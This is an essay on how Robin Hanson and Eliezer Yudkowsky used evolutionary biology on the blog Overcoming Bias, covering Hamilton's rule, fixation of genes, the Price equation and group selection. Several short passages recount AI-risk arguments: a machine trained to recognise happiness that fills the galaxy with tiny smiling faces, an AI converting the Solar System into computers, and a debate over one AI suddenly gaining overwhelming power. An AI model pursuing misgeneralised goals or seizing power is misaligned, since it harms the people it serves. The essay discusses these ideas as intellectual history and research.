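# Evolutionary psychology and AI risk on the blog Overcoming Bias, 2006 to 2008

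## The blog, its writers and the biology they took for granted

Overcoming Bias is a blog about errors of human judgement. The economist Robin Hanson started it in November 2006 as a group project, and until early 2009 he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of its posts. By "bias" they meant roughly a mistake that people repeatedly make in the same direction, such as overrating their own knowledge. Many posts traced these mistakes, and human desires more generally, to natural selection. Yudkowsky also concluded from the same biology that a powerful AI would not share human aims unless its builders gave it those aims. His posts on evolution became standard reading among the people now called rationalists.

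The blog opened on 20 November 2006 with two posts by Hanson. Three days later a blogger's post, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), announced it as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. (Transhumanists hope to use technology to improve the human body and mind.) According to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, one of the earliest saved copies of the site lists 21 contributors. They include Hanson, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg, Carl Shulman, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Michael Huemer, Guy Kahane and Rebecca Roache, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, and the programmer Hal Finney.

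Hanson wrote in his statement of purpose that human minds naturally tend towards overconfidence and wishful thinking, and also towards believing that they have already corrected for this. He proposed that people spend a bit less effort on each particular question and a bit more on the general skill of being less biased. One early reader praised the blog in *Overcoming Bias* (2007), a post on his own site, but said he was puzzled by that agenda.

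In a short autobiography reprinted on Midas Oracle's *Robin Hanson* page, Hanson describes himself as addicted to "viewquakes", insights that overturn his picture of the world. He took master's degrees in physics and in the philosophy of science, spent nine years on AI and related research at Lockheed, at NASA and on his own, and finished a doctorate in social science in 1997. His best-known idea was the prediction market, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He won tenure at George Mason University in 2005 and became a research associate of the Oxford institute at about the time the blog opened. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page lists his research papers, which cover many subjects, including the evolutionary psychology of health care.

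Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in July 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had been writing about machines smarter than people since 1996. He studied bias as a means to an end. In a comment on an Overcoming Bias post of 2 December 2006, a contributor who is very probably Yudkowsky explains that he is there "to collect technique and allies" for a goal he puts above everything else.

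Evolution was a topic on the blog from its first day. Hanson's other opening post, *Hide Sociobiology Like Sex?*, disagreed with the psychologist David Barash, who had argued that schools should teach evolutionary accounts of selfishness late and with caution, as they teach sex. Hanson replied that Barash had given no good reason for the delay. He suspected that adults who praise unselfishness to children stand to benefit when children are unselfish, and he closed by asking what people give up by overcoming bias.

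### Genes, fitness and Hamilton's rule

Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for readers who already knew some biology or would go and learn it. A gene is a stretch of heritable DNA that affects how an organism is built. Genes come in variants, and copying errors create new ones. Natural selection occurs when a variant's effects cause it to leave more copies than other variants of the same gene. In his post *An Alien God* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the example of genes that help rabbits evade foxes, which become more common among rabbits, and genes that help foxes catch rabbits, which become more common among foxes.

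An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped its bearers' ancestors leave more copies of their genes. A rabbit's running legs are an example. Because the definition depends only on past effects, a trait can be an adaptation without benefiting the organism that has it now.

Fitness, in the older sense, is an organism's expected number of offspring. That measure has trouble accounting for worker ants and bees, which raise their mother's young and usually have none themselves. Darwin, in a line that Evers quotes, wrote that the problem had at first seemed to him "insuperable". The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the now standard answer in the 1960s. An animal's relatives carry copies of its genes, so a gene that leads the animal to help them can spread. Inclusive fitness therefore counts an individual's own reproduction together with its effect on the reproduction of its kin. Biologists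 usually apply the measure to individuals, but Yudkowsky applies it to genes. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), for instance, he writes of "inclusive genetic fitness" as the only thing that selection rewards in a gene, meaning how well the gene's effects spread copies of it, including the copies in relatives.

Hamilton's rule states when a gene for helping a relative will spread:

*r* × *B* > *C*

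Here *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is their relatedness, the chance that the relative carries the same gene by descent from a shared ancestor. (Evers writes the rule in the equivalent form *C*/*B* < *b*, where *b* is relatedness.) For full brothers, *r* is one half. Suppose a man has a gene from his mother. She had two versions of that stretch of DNA and passed one to each son at random, so the chance that his brother received the same one is one half. The same holds for genes from the father.

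In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky imagines a gene that leads its bearer to give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. He doesn't name Hamilton or do the multiplication. The gene loses one unit's worth of copies through the giver and gains an average of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 through the brother, so it spreads. With a half-brother, where *r* is 0.25, the gain is only 0.75, and with a first cousin it is 0.375, so a gene for the same sacrifice would die out. Hamilton measured costs and benefits in offspring, so this calculation assumes that a unit of resources would add as many offspring for the brother as for the giver.

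The animals in the example don't have to know the rule. A gene that made an animal fond of its nestmates would satisfy it, as long as nestmates were usually siblings. Much of what Yudkowsky later wrote about human beings, and then about AI, starts from this difference between what an animal feels and the arithmetic that explains why the feeling evolved.

### Evolutionary psychology by 2006

Evolutionary psychology studies the mind as a set of adaptations to ancestral conditions, and is most closely associated with John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. It grew out of the contentious sociobiology of the 1970s. Evolving Thoughts' *evopsychopathy 1 conditions for sociobiology*, a critic's history, treats it as sociobiology under a new name, which its champions adopted after years of political attack.

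By 2006, evolutionary psychology's boldest claim was that natural selection in our distant ancestors had genetically hard-wired many modern human behaviours. Coyne (2006), in *Many behaviors of modern humans were genetically hard-wired*, gave this as his example of an idea that is dangerous and possibly true. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist who accepts Darwin's theory, said "possibly" because many of the conjectures are hard or impossible to test. Researchers also disagreed about method. Eric Smith, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and Kim Hill, in a review whose abstract appears in *Maimonides For The Hard of Hearing* (2006), distinguish scholars who look for psychological mechanisms from scholars who ask how well behaviour fits its environment. They add that growing attention from the popular media was making the dispute worse. Hanson and Yudkowsky took the first approach, writing about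 psychological mechanisms, and seldom discussed whether the field's claims justified such confidence.

Popular books such as Robert Wright's *The Moral Animal* (1994) had spread these ideas well beyond biology departments. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan was still quoting Wright's book on Econlib (2010), but that is weak evidence of what Hanson or Yudkowsky had read by 2006. Their own writing is better evidence. Hanson discussed Barash and "selfish genes" on the blog's first day without explaining either, and Yudkowsky had by then been reasoning in these terms for at least five years.

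### Bias, evolution and AI before the blog

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a long design proposal for an AI whose behaviour people would call friendly. Yudkowsky began with the stories people already told about AI, in which AIs are enemies who may revolt, allies who may betray, or comrades whose affection may fail. He traced these plots to human social instincts, which he attributed to evolution, and one of his headings reads "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". A machine has no such ancestry, so there is no reason to expect it to have these instincts.

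Another heading, "Observer-Biased Beliefs Evolve in Imperfectly Deceptive Social Organisms", concerns bias. The idea is that animals that argue for their own advantage but lie badly will persuade better if they sincerely believe in their own merits, so selection favours flattering beliefs about oneself.

In 2001 this reasoning was reassuring. If rebellion is a habit of evolved social animals, the robot uprising is a human fantasy, and Yudkowsky called the idea of political rebellion by AIs an absurdity. He did think that failure could deprive humanity of its future. He also considered an AI that is told to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the whole Solar System into computing equipment to do it. But he answered that everyone in the audience can see that this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood what the audience understands might need no compromise in its design.

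In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) attacked what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will go on producing good things because it has done so in the past. He argued in part that our past success is weak evidence of the odds, because only survivors can look back. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it starts, before anyone there could wonder about it, the survivors on the other planets would still see a long record of success.

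Bostrom then described two futures in which evolution continues and everything worth having disappears. Both involve uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. In one, uploads compete by handing over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until the economy runs with nobody conscious in it. In the other, minds stay conscious but spend all their time on drudgery, because play, art and friendship no longer help them compete. He did not predict either future, but he took both seriously because human desires already differ from what selection would favour. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm at every opportunity, and very few men do. Our pleasures helped our ancestors to reproduce, but they may not help future competitors. He mentioned AI only briefly, in the opening pages, where he included a self-improving AI with a badly chosen goal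 in a list of sudden catastrophes.

In *Two draft papers*, a message sent to several mailing lists in June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) announced two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing. One chapter was about cognitive biases and the other about AI, and he advised anyone who meant to read both to start with the one on biases.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) reviewed decades of experiments on human error and considered what each meant for thinking about disasters. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember a human extinction. They also misjudge combinations of events. Seven independent events that each have a 90 per cent chance will all happen about 48 per cent of the time, and people tend to guess too high. At least one of seven independent events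 that each have a 10 per cent chance will happen about 52 per cent of the time, and people tend to guess too low. Extinction is like the second case, since any one of several causes would be enough. A reader who accepts this will begin the AI chapter already inclined to distrust his own sense that the danger is far-fetched, so it makes sense to put the bias chapter first. The experiments are evidence about human judgement, but they cannot show that any particular danger is likely, and a bias towards vivid stories could just as well inflate a fear of AI.

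The AI chapter, later titled *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drew criticism within days. In it Yudkowsky criticised the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that designers train machines to recognise human happiness and then make that recognition the machines' basic motive. Yudkowsky suggested that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would hardly be fooled by those. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that "fooled" was the wrong word, because the machine would be doing what its training had made it do, and this looks stupid only by comparison with what the programmers had wanted. He admitted that he had made the same mistake for some years, and said that he no longer held the ideas of *Creating Friendly AI*. He kept that design's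 evolutionary premise, though, and by 2006 he used it mainly to warn of danger.

Hanson (2006) replied on 10 June in *Two draft papers*. He called the bias chapter excellent but said he got stuck in the AI chapter on the idea that one isolated AI could suddenly go from negligible to overwhelming power. He also argued from biology. Animals share DNA across a species, so any one family's improvements are small compared with what it receives from the rest through sex. People share knowledge through language, with the same result. Hanson asked why an AI's improvements should stay inside that AI when others could copy them or trade for them. The two men were therefore already having their main disagreement about AI, with evolution as evidence, five months before the blog existed.

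### What the blog added

The pace of publication was new in November 2006, and in time so was the readership. LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* page lists 48 posts between 20 November and 14 December, with only one day missed. Hanson wrote 24, Finney nine and Yudkowsky five. None of the 48 titles mentions AI. A chapter in an academic volume would not reach readers until 2008, whereas a post could get comments within hours, and its author could answer them in the next post.

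Hanson did not at first think of himself as writing for the public. He told Midas Oracle that he preferred the word "forum" because the contributors were mainly talking to each other and did not mind if others listened. Others did listen, and by March 2007 Caplan was quoting Yudkowsky on his own blog. In October 2008 a reader working through the archives recommended them to friends in nameandnature (2008) and singled out Yudkowsky as an interesting character. By then the archives held a long run of posts on evolution, which Yudkowsky had begun in earnest with *An Alien God* on 2 November 2007.

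## Natural selection as a designer without a mind

In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky argued that if a single designer had made both foxes and rabbits, he was working against himself, because foxes' bodies are good at catching rabbits and rabbits' bodies are good at escaping from foxes. Nobody who designs a toaster oven adds one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. Yudkowsky was responding to the argument that living things must have had a maker because they look as if they were made for a purpose. This was the obvious explanation before Darwin, and the theologian William Paley defended it by arguing that anyone who finds a watch can infer a watchmaker.

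Natural selection explains the conflict easily because it acts separately on rabbits and foxes, and nothing adds up the results for both. Yudkowsky therefore wrote of "evolutions" in the plural, one for each breeding population. A commenter pointed out that a toaster does contain opposing parts, since a latch holds the contact closed and a thermostat releases it. Yudkowsky replied that this is only a switch. Once the latch opens, no other part of the toaster works to restore the current.

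The same reasoning accounts for nature's cruelty. Darwin could not believe that a kind and all-powerful God had deliberately created the Ichneumon wasps, whose sting paralyses a caterpillar so that their larvae can eat it alive. An anaesthetic in the sting would cost the wasp almost nothing. Old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out, and since they have finished breeding, a quick death would cost their genes nothing either. But a low cost isn't enough. A gene for painless death would have to leave more copies of itself than the alternative, and it leaves about the same number. (An old elephant may still help its relatives, which Hamilton's rule would count, but that gives no reason for its death to be painless.)

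Selection also lacks foresight. In the human retina, the light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that carry their signals, and the nerves leave through a hole that causes a blind spot. Some other animals have the cells in front. An engineer could turn the cells and reroute the nerves in one revision, but no single mutation does both, and an animal with half the change is blind, so selection works against it however good the finished eye would have been. Yudkowsky also used taste as an example. An engineer would have made fatty food taste worse to people who had eaten too much of it, but our ancestors were nearly always short of calories and so passed on a plain liking for them. This example is weaker because, as one commenter objected, the body does produce some cravings for nutrients it lacks.

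These limits make the theory testable. Yudkowsky quoted the biologist George Williams, who noticed that many people think rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of those who might step on them. Natural selection could not produce a rattle for that purpose, because a gene for a better rattle can spread only by leaving more copies among rattlesnakes. One reader wondered how a rattle could have begun, and another replied that snakes without rattles often vibrate their tails too, which makes a faint buzz. Each slightly louder tail could have been an improvement on the last.

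### Why Yudkowsky called it an optimisation process

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky called natural selection the first optimisation process ever to exist. He uses the term for anything that steers outcomes towards a small set of results. It is more specific than "selection", which means only that some things last or multiply and others don't. Very few of the possible arrangements of an eye's cells would let an animal see, yet selection has produced such arrangements more than once. Human engineers also produce rare and useful arrangements, but by thinking ahead. Yudkowsky could use the term for both and compare them without crediting evolution with a mind.

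A sceptic could answer that evolution is only a history, so it doesn't steer anything. Yudkowsky himself described it in *An Alien God* as "the frozen history of which organisms did in fact reproduce". A commenter on the later post similarly complained that evolution only diversifies, since anything physics permits gets a chance.

The objection fails because a population's history affects what comes next. Genes are a record of that history, and cells use them to build the next generation. Once a gene for speed is common among rabbits, most new rabbits are fast, and the next small improvement arises in an animal that is already fast. Over many generations, this brings a population to forms that mutation alone would practically never produce. Mutation does create variety, as the commenter said, but selection then removes most of it. According to a theorem in *Information Geometry 16*, the square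 of the rate at which a population "learns" equals the variance of its fitness. This rate is a defined measure of how fast the proportions of different types change, so the "learning" needs no mind. If all types are equally fit, the rate is zero.

The objection is still partly valid against the word "optimisation", which suggests a goal that someone could write down beforehand. No such goal exists in a population of rabbits, and which rabbits are fit depends on the foxes, the weather and the other rabbits.

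### How often a useful gene spreads, and how fast

Yudkowsky used numbers to show how weak this process is. If animals with a new gene have on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as animals without it, the gene has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population. For an advantage of 3 per cent (*s* = 0.03), which is large for a mutation, the chance is 6 per cent. Otherwise the gene disappears, usually within a few generations, because it starts in a single animal and that animal or its few descendants have bad luck.

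The formula follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the gene's line of copies never dies out, and assume that each copy leaves a random number of copies, averaging 1 + *s* and following a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent rare events). The line dies out only if the lines of all those copies die out, so

1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*)

When *s* and *p* are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + *s*)*p* + *p*²/2. The equation then reduces to *sp* = *p*²/2, so *p* = 2*s*. This result depends on the assumption about offspring. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The Probability of Fixation of a Slightly Advantageous Allele* explains that more variation in the number of offspring lowers the chance, because it leaves more room for bad luck. The formula also fails in very small populations. According to teaching slides from the University of Utah,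 a gene behaves almost as if it had no advantage when the population size times *s* is below 1. For a 3 per cent advantage, that means fewer than about 33 animals.

A gene that does spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach everyone, where *N* is the population size. The ratio of animals with the gene to animals without it is multiplied by 1 + *s* each generation. It starts near 1/*N*, when one animal has the gene, and ends near *N*, when only one lacks it. The ratio therefore grows by a factor of *N*², which takes about ln(*N*²)/*s* generations. For *N* = 100,000 and *s* = 0.03, this is 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or about 768. In a population of 500,000 the gene takes 875 generations, only 107 more. A gene with a 1 per cent advantage in a population of a million takes 2,763. A mutation with no advantage that happens to spread takes about 4*N* generations, according to *Evolution 14 how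 a single mutation spreads everywhere* (2007), or 400,000 in a population of 100,000.

A mutation can take longer to arise and take hold than to spread through a population. Yudkowsky assumed one copying error per hundred million bases (the units of DNA) in each generation. In a population of a million, a particular mutation then appears about once every hundred generations. If each appearance has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, it will take an average of about 17 appearances, or 1,700 generations, to get one that does. That mutation then needs about 920 more generations to spread.

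Complicated organs evolve more slowly still, because their parts depend on each other. Suppose gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While only 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that A has to become common first, then B, then an improved A, with each step taking something like a thousand generations. He contrasted this with a programmer who designs a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, and later extended the comparison to AI.

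These steps can overlap. In the comments, Yudkowsky accepted that B would have a substantial advantage once half the population had A, and by the reasoning above, A reaches that point in half the time it takes to spread through the whole population. Genes that don't depend on each other can spread at the same time because, as *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) points out, selection acts on many genes at once. The thousand-generation steps therefore apply to chains of dependent parts and are a poor guide to how fast a whole organism can change.

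### The 25-megabyte limit

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (4 November 2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much useful information selection can maintain in a genome. The calculation failed, and he added a warning near the top of the post.

Yudkowsky began with a limit on how fast natural selection can work. If two parents have 16 children and only two of the children breed, selection has picked one possibility in eight. That is three bits of information, since each bit halves the possibilities. He put the figure for mammals at roughly one bit per generation, shared among all the genes in the population. The idea goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a version he published in 1995. In this version, if each pair has *n* offspring, the information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour grows by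 less than about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation.

Yudkowsky next used a rule that biologists sometimes sum up as "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors create them. A mutation that kills one bearer in 10,000 will reach about 10,000 animals before it causes a death, so mild mutations cause as many deaths as severe ones. With one error per hundred million bases, a genome with a hundred million useful bases picks up about one harmful mutation per generation. Yudkowsky took that to be the most that one bit of selection could remove. Each base holds two bits, so the useful part of the human genome could be at most 25 megabytes. The whole genome has three billion bases, or 750 megabytes, so nearly all of it would have to be junk.

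The computer scientist Scott Aaronson first objected that Yudkowsky had confused two senses of "information". After rereading the post, he withdrew the objection because the argument rested on copying errors. He then suggested that a genome could in principle get around the limit with an error-correcting code, in which some genes make up for damage to others, but he thought this unlikely in practice. Another commenter, Cyan, cited a 1999 paper by the physicist David MacKay, who had found that sexual reproduction changes the limit completely.

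Yudkowsky wrote a small simulation to test his rule. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. At a mutation rate of 0.1 per position in the genome, his rule predicted that ten useful positions would last, but about twenty did. Another commenter, Wei Dai, rewrote the program to run faster and tried a genome of 1,000 positions with a mutation rate of 0.005. The rule predicted about 200 useful positions, but the population kept about 947. Wei Dai found that the number grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, while Yudkowsky had expected it to grow with the plain inverse. A later reader removed sexual reproduction from the program. The population then kept 6 positions at a rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05 and 27 at 0.025. The number roughly doubled each time the rate halved, so the rule had the right form for animals that reproduce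 without sex.

In MacKay's model, sex makes selection much faster. Each of *G* positions in a genome is either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. In a random population the average fitness is *G*/2, and individuals typically differ from it by about half the square root of *G*. Discarding the worse half raises the average by about 0.4√*G*, or 4,000 for a genome of a hundred million positions. When the survivors mate, recombination (the shuffling of the two parents' genes) keeps the new average and restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain as much again. Without recombination, offspring differ from their parent only by new mutations, which are mostly harmful once the genome is good, and MacKay found that the gain falls to about one bit per generation.

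The same reasoning refutes the 25-megabyte limit. One death can remove many harmful mutations, because the animals that fail to breed tend to carry more of them than average. If animals carry *M* harmful mutations on average, removing the worse half of the population lowers that average by roughly √*M*. Harmful mutations therefore don't accumulate as long as each genome gains fewer than about √*M* new ones per generation. With an error rate of *u* per base, this allows a genome of up to about 1/*u*² bases. For *u* = 10⁻⁸ that is 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times the size of the human genome.

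Wei Dai used an exam to explain how one bit of selection can improve thousands of positions. A student knows none of the answers to a hundred true-or-false questions, and a friend who has stolen the answer key can send her a single bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If he instead tells her whether "true" or "false" is more common, and she writes that for every question, her expected score rises to about 54. Each answer becomes only slightly more likely to be right, but the gains add up over a hundred questions.

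Yudkowsky accepted that his calculation had failed. In his addendum he asked readers to cite only Williams's older arguments for a limit and the Human Genome Project's count of about 25,000 genes. He repeated the concession in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a wiki entry written with others. He still thought that a one-bit limit might hold and that his mistake was in converting bits into bases.

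Worden defends the one-bit limit for sexual species too. He calls MacKay's adding up of good positions absurd, because fitness is at least a product of many factors, and an animal dies if one essential enzyme fails. This is not enough to refute MacKay's model, which only ranks animals and discards the worse half, because ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by a sum of logarithms. Worden argues more convincingly that the parts of an eye or a brain have to fit together, so a gene may help in one combination and harm in another. Recombination would then break up good combinations as well as bad ones. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), the link between deaths and information gained holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination. Nobody in the 2007 discussion produced a reliable figure for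 animals like us.

### The Price equation

Yudkowsky's pick for the most important equation in evolutionary biology came from George Price, an American who published it in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × *d*)

Here *z* is the trait, such as height, and *w* is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The last term is an average over all parents, and *d* is the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, *d* is zero and the covariance equals the total change.

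The trait can also be whether an animal has a particular gene, with *z* = 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If half the population has a gene with a 3 per cent advantage, the covariance is about 0.0074, so the gene's share rises from 50 to 50.74 per cent in a generation. If only 1 per cent have it, its share rises to just 1.03 per cent. The same advantage produces a smaller change when the gene is rare because there is much less variation for selection to act on.

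Yudkowsky applied the equation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (17 November 2007), a reply to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought selection pressure was inevitable wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure there would be. Companies compete, and some go bankrupt, but a company's character depends heavily on its leaders, and a spin-off may not resemble the parent firm for long, so the effects of selection fade after a few generations. DNA keeps its content for millions of generations, which is long enough for a gene to spread over 768 generations and for another gene to build on it.

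Yudkowsky compared companies with stars. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be in the sky when we look, so in one sense the visible stars have been selected. But a long-lived star doesn't pass on its features to new stars, and no astronomer expects to find complicated machinery inside stars that helps them burn longer. For the same reason, he credited the complex features of companies mainly to the people who designed them.

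His other case was nanodevices, hypothetical molecular machines that build copies of themselves. They could copy their instructions perfectly for thousands of generations and might still not evolve, because designers could encrypt the instructions so that any error would scramble them completely. Nearly all working devices would then be identical, and with so little variation the covariance would be close to zero. The devices might also use up the available material after a few generations and stop replicating.

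The argument about nanodevices is sound if the encryption works. The argument about companies is weaker, because the equation is true by definition, so the conclusion depends on how well companies pass on their traits. Yudkowsky considered spin-offs, but firms also copy each other's methods, as he had noted in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. That copying could preserve a useful practice long after the firm that invented it is gone. But people usually choose what to copy, so this would still be a poor example of design without a mind.

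### Selection that destroys a species

In the Price equation, *w* is relative, so a gene that helps every member of a species equally does not become more common as a result. In *Evolving to Extinction*, another post from November 2007, Yudkowsky imagined a "Frodo gene" that causes its bearer to die saving the whole species. The survivors all benefit, whether or not they have the gene, and the gene becomes rarer. If such emergencies keep happening, the gene disappears and the species then goes extinct.

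Sex ratios in real animals show the same thing. If mothers in one group each have two sons and two daughters, and mothers in another each have one son and three daughters, the second group will have 50 per cent more grandchildren. Yet most species produce the sexes in roughly equal numbers. Every child has one father and one mother, so where males are scarce, each male has more children on average than each female, and a parent who produces extra sons has more grandchildren than its neighbours. Genes for producing sons therefore spread until the advantage is gone, even though the group would grow faster with more daughters.

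Yudkowsky described a gene on the male sex chromosome of certain mice that causes a father to have only sons, all carrying the gene. It leaves twice as many copies of itself as the ordinary chromosome does. If one male in a thousand had it and mating were random, about half of all males would have it after ten generations and 97 per cent after fifteen, by which time fewer than one birth in fifty would be female. The gene would keep its advantage over the normal version throughout. It remains rare in nature, and Yudkowsky mentioned a speculation that this is because the small groups of mice it takes over die out. He knew of no case in which anyone had observed a species evolving to extinction, though he thought it had probably happened to many diseases.

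The last route to extinction he describes begins with a gene that looks entirely beneficial. In this hypothetical, a sexual species evolves a perfect way of copying DNA. Most mutations do harm, so animals with the new mechanism have healthier offspring, and their descendants can still acquire any useful mutation that arises in the others by mating with them. The mechanism spreads to every member of the species, and mutation stops. When an ice age begins thousands of years later, no new variants appear that could cope with the cold, and the species dies out.

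## Group selection and the habit of judging other designers by ourselves

Natural selection does not prevent a species from breeding itself to extinction, but before the mid-1960s many biologists thought it did. Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (7 November 2007) described how Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and others came to believe that predators limit their breeding to avoid running out of prey.

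Their explanation was group selection, which favours a trait because it helps the group, even at a cost to the individual. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) explains the reasoning. A group that breeds without limit exhausts its food supply and dies out, so groups whose members hold back are more likely to survive. If the restraint has a genetic basis, it should become more common as restrained groups replace the others. Similar ideas spread to the study of humans. In *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, Tooby (2023) recalls that the anthropologist Marvin Harris explained warfare and male supremacy as a form of population control.

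### Why restraint usually loses

Yudkowsky used foxes and rabbits to explain the difficulty because he had forgotten which species the biologists had argued about. If some foxes restrain themselves by having fewer cubs, more rabbits survive, but any fox can eat those rabbits. Within any one group, unrestrained foxes therefore leave more offspring than restrained foxes do. Restraint can spread only if groups with many restrained foxes grow fast enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

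An invented example shows when this happens. Two groups have 100 foxes each. An unrestrained fox leaves 1 + *p* offspring, where *p* is the share of restrained foxes in its group, and a restrained fox leaves 0.1 fewer. If the first group starts with 80 restrained foxes and the second with 20, the restrained share falls from 80 to 79.1 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 18.6 per cent in the second. But the first group leaves 172 offspring and the second only 118, so the restrained share of all foxes rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent. If the groups start with 55 and 45 restrained foxes instead, they grow at similar rates and the overall share falls to 48.4 per cent.

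Yudkowsky gave the general condition for restraint to spread:

*C*/*B* < *F*<sub>ST</sub>

*C* is the cost to the restrained animal and *B* is the benefit to its neighbours. *F*<sub>ST</sub> is the share of the trait's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. Yudkowsky described it as the average relatedness between an animal and its neighbours, which makes the condition a version of Hamilton's rule with neighbours in place of brothers. In the example, *C*/*B* is 0.1. *F*<sub>ST</sub> is 0.36 when the groups start with 80 and 20 restrained foxes, and 0.01 when they start with 55 and 45.

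Large groups seldom differ enough from one another for group selection to favour altruism. If groups form at random, *F*<sub>ST</sub> is about 1 divided by the group size, or 0.04 for groups of 25 and 0.02 for groups of 50. Yudkowsky cited a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism reduced an animal's fitness by 3 per cent and purely altruistic groups did twice as well as purely selfish ones. Migrants replaced a fifth of the animals that died. Altruists and selfish animals both persisted. The altruists disappeared when either the group size or the fitness loss was doubled, and few or none remained when the benefit was halved. The rough rule predicts these results, because *C*/*B* starts at 0.03, just below the *F*<sub>ST</sub> of 0.04, and each change makes *C*/*B* larger than *F*<sub>ST</sub>. The simulated groups did not form at random, though, so the close fit is partly luck.

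Sinervo adds that individuals reproduce much faster than groups. A gene for unrestrained breeding can therefore take over a group long before the group runs out of food.

Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected that many animals do have small families. One pointed out that rabbits under stress reabsorb their unborn young. Yudkowsky answered that a mother may raise more survivors from four large eggs than from eight small ones, so individual selection can favour the smaller clutch. Another reader imagined a famine in which foxes with fewer cubs waste less energy on young that would starve anyway, and called this group selection. Others replied that the fox herself benefits and any help to the group is a side effect.

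In 1966, George Williams proposed that biologists should assume the simplest form of natural selection is enough to explain cases like these, unless the evidence clearly shows that it isn't (quoted in *Multilevel selection*, Goodnight 2005). According to Yudkowsky, Williams also compared apparent cases of restraint with what would be best for the individual animal and found a close match. Yudkowsky thought observation did more than the mathematics to settle the argument, because the animals in dispute did not restrain their breeding, and populations of predators and prey crash all the time.

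### Wade's flour beetles

About ten years after the controversy, the biologist Michael Wade created strong group selection in the laboratory, though it seemed very unlikely in nature. In Yudkowsky's account, Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to restrain their breeding. Yudkowsky thought this outcome was obvious in retrospect, and that the group selectionists had missed it because they were looking for something beautiful.

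*Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade, 1976) describes a larger experiment, in which Wade kept many separate populations of the red flour beetle and selected among them every 37 days. He favoured the populations with the most adults in one treatment and those with the fewest in another. In a control series he did not select between populations, so any change came from selection among the beetles inside each one. The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50.

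Yudkowsky left out the treatment for larger populations and the controls. In the controls, where Wade did not select among groups, selection within groups still reduced the number of adults. That makes sense if cannibalism was part of the cause, because a beetle benefits from eating another's eggs. In the treatment for small populations, selection between groups and selection within them therefore both favored fewer adults. The treatment for large populations is a better test of group selection because the two worked against each other. Goodnight lists a dozen sets of laboratory studies, most of them on flour beetles and several by Wade, and reports a significant response to group selection in every one.

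Yudkowsky also oversimplified the outcome. Wade named four causes of the differences in population size: cannibalism, fecundity (the number of eggs that females lay), speed of development and body weight. If females in the small populations laid fewer eggs, some of the beetles did what Yudkowsky said they had not done, although only because an experimenter was rewarding their group for it.

The detail about female larvae looks like a mistake, since Wade's summary of the experiment doesn't give the sex of the victims. Blaming only the adults is also misleading. When Flinn and Campbell measured egg-eating in the same species over four days, larvae ate 12 eggs, adult females seven and adult males two. This is a guess, but someone may have turned a finding about which beetles do the eating into one about which beetles get eaten.

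In a comment thread titled *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader argued that the beetles prove group selection works, because Wade selected for small populations and got them, even if the means was cannibalism. The reader was right about that, but Yudkowsky's argument still holds because it was about the means. The group selectionists had predicted a particular way of keeping numbers down, and none of them had suggested cannibalism.

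### The case for multilevel selection

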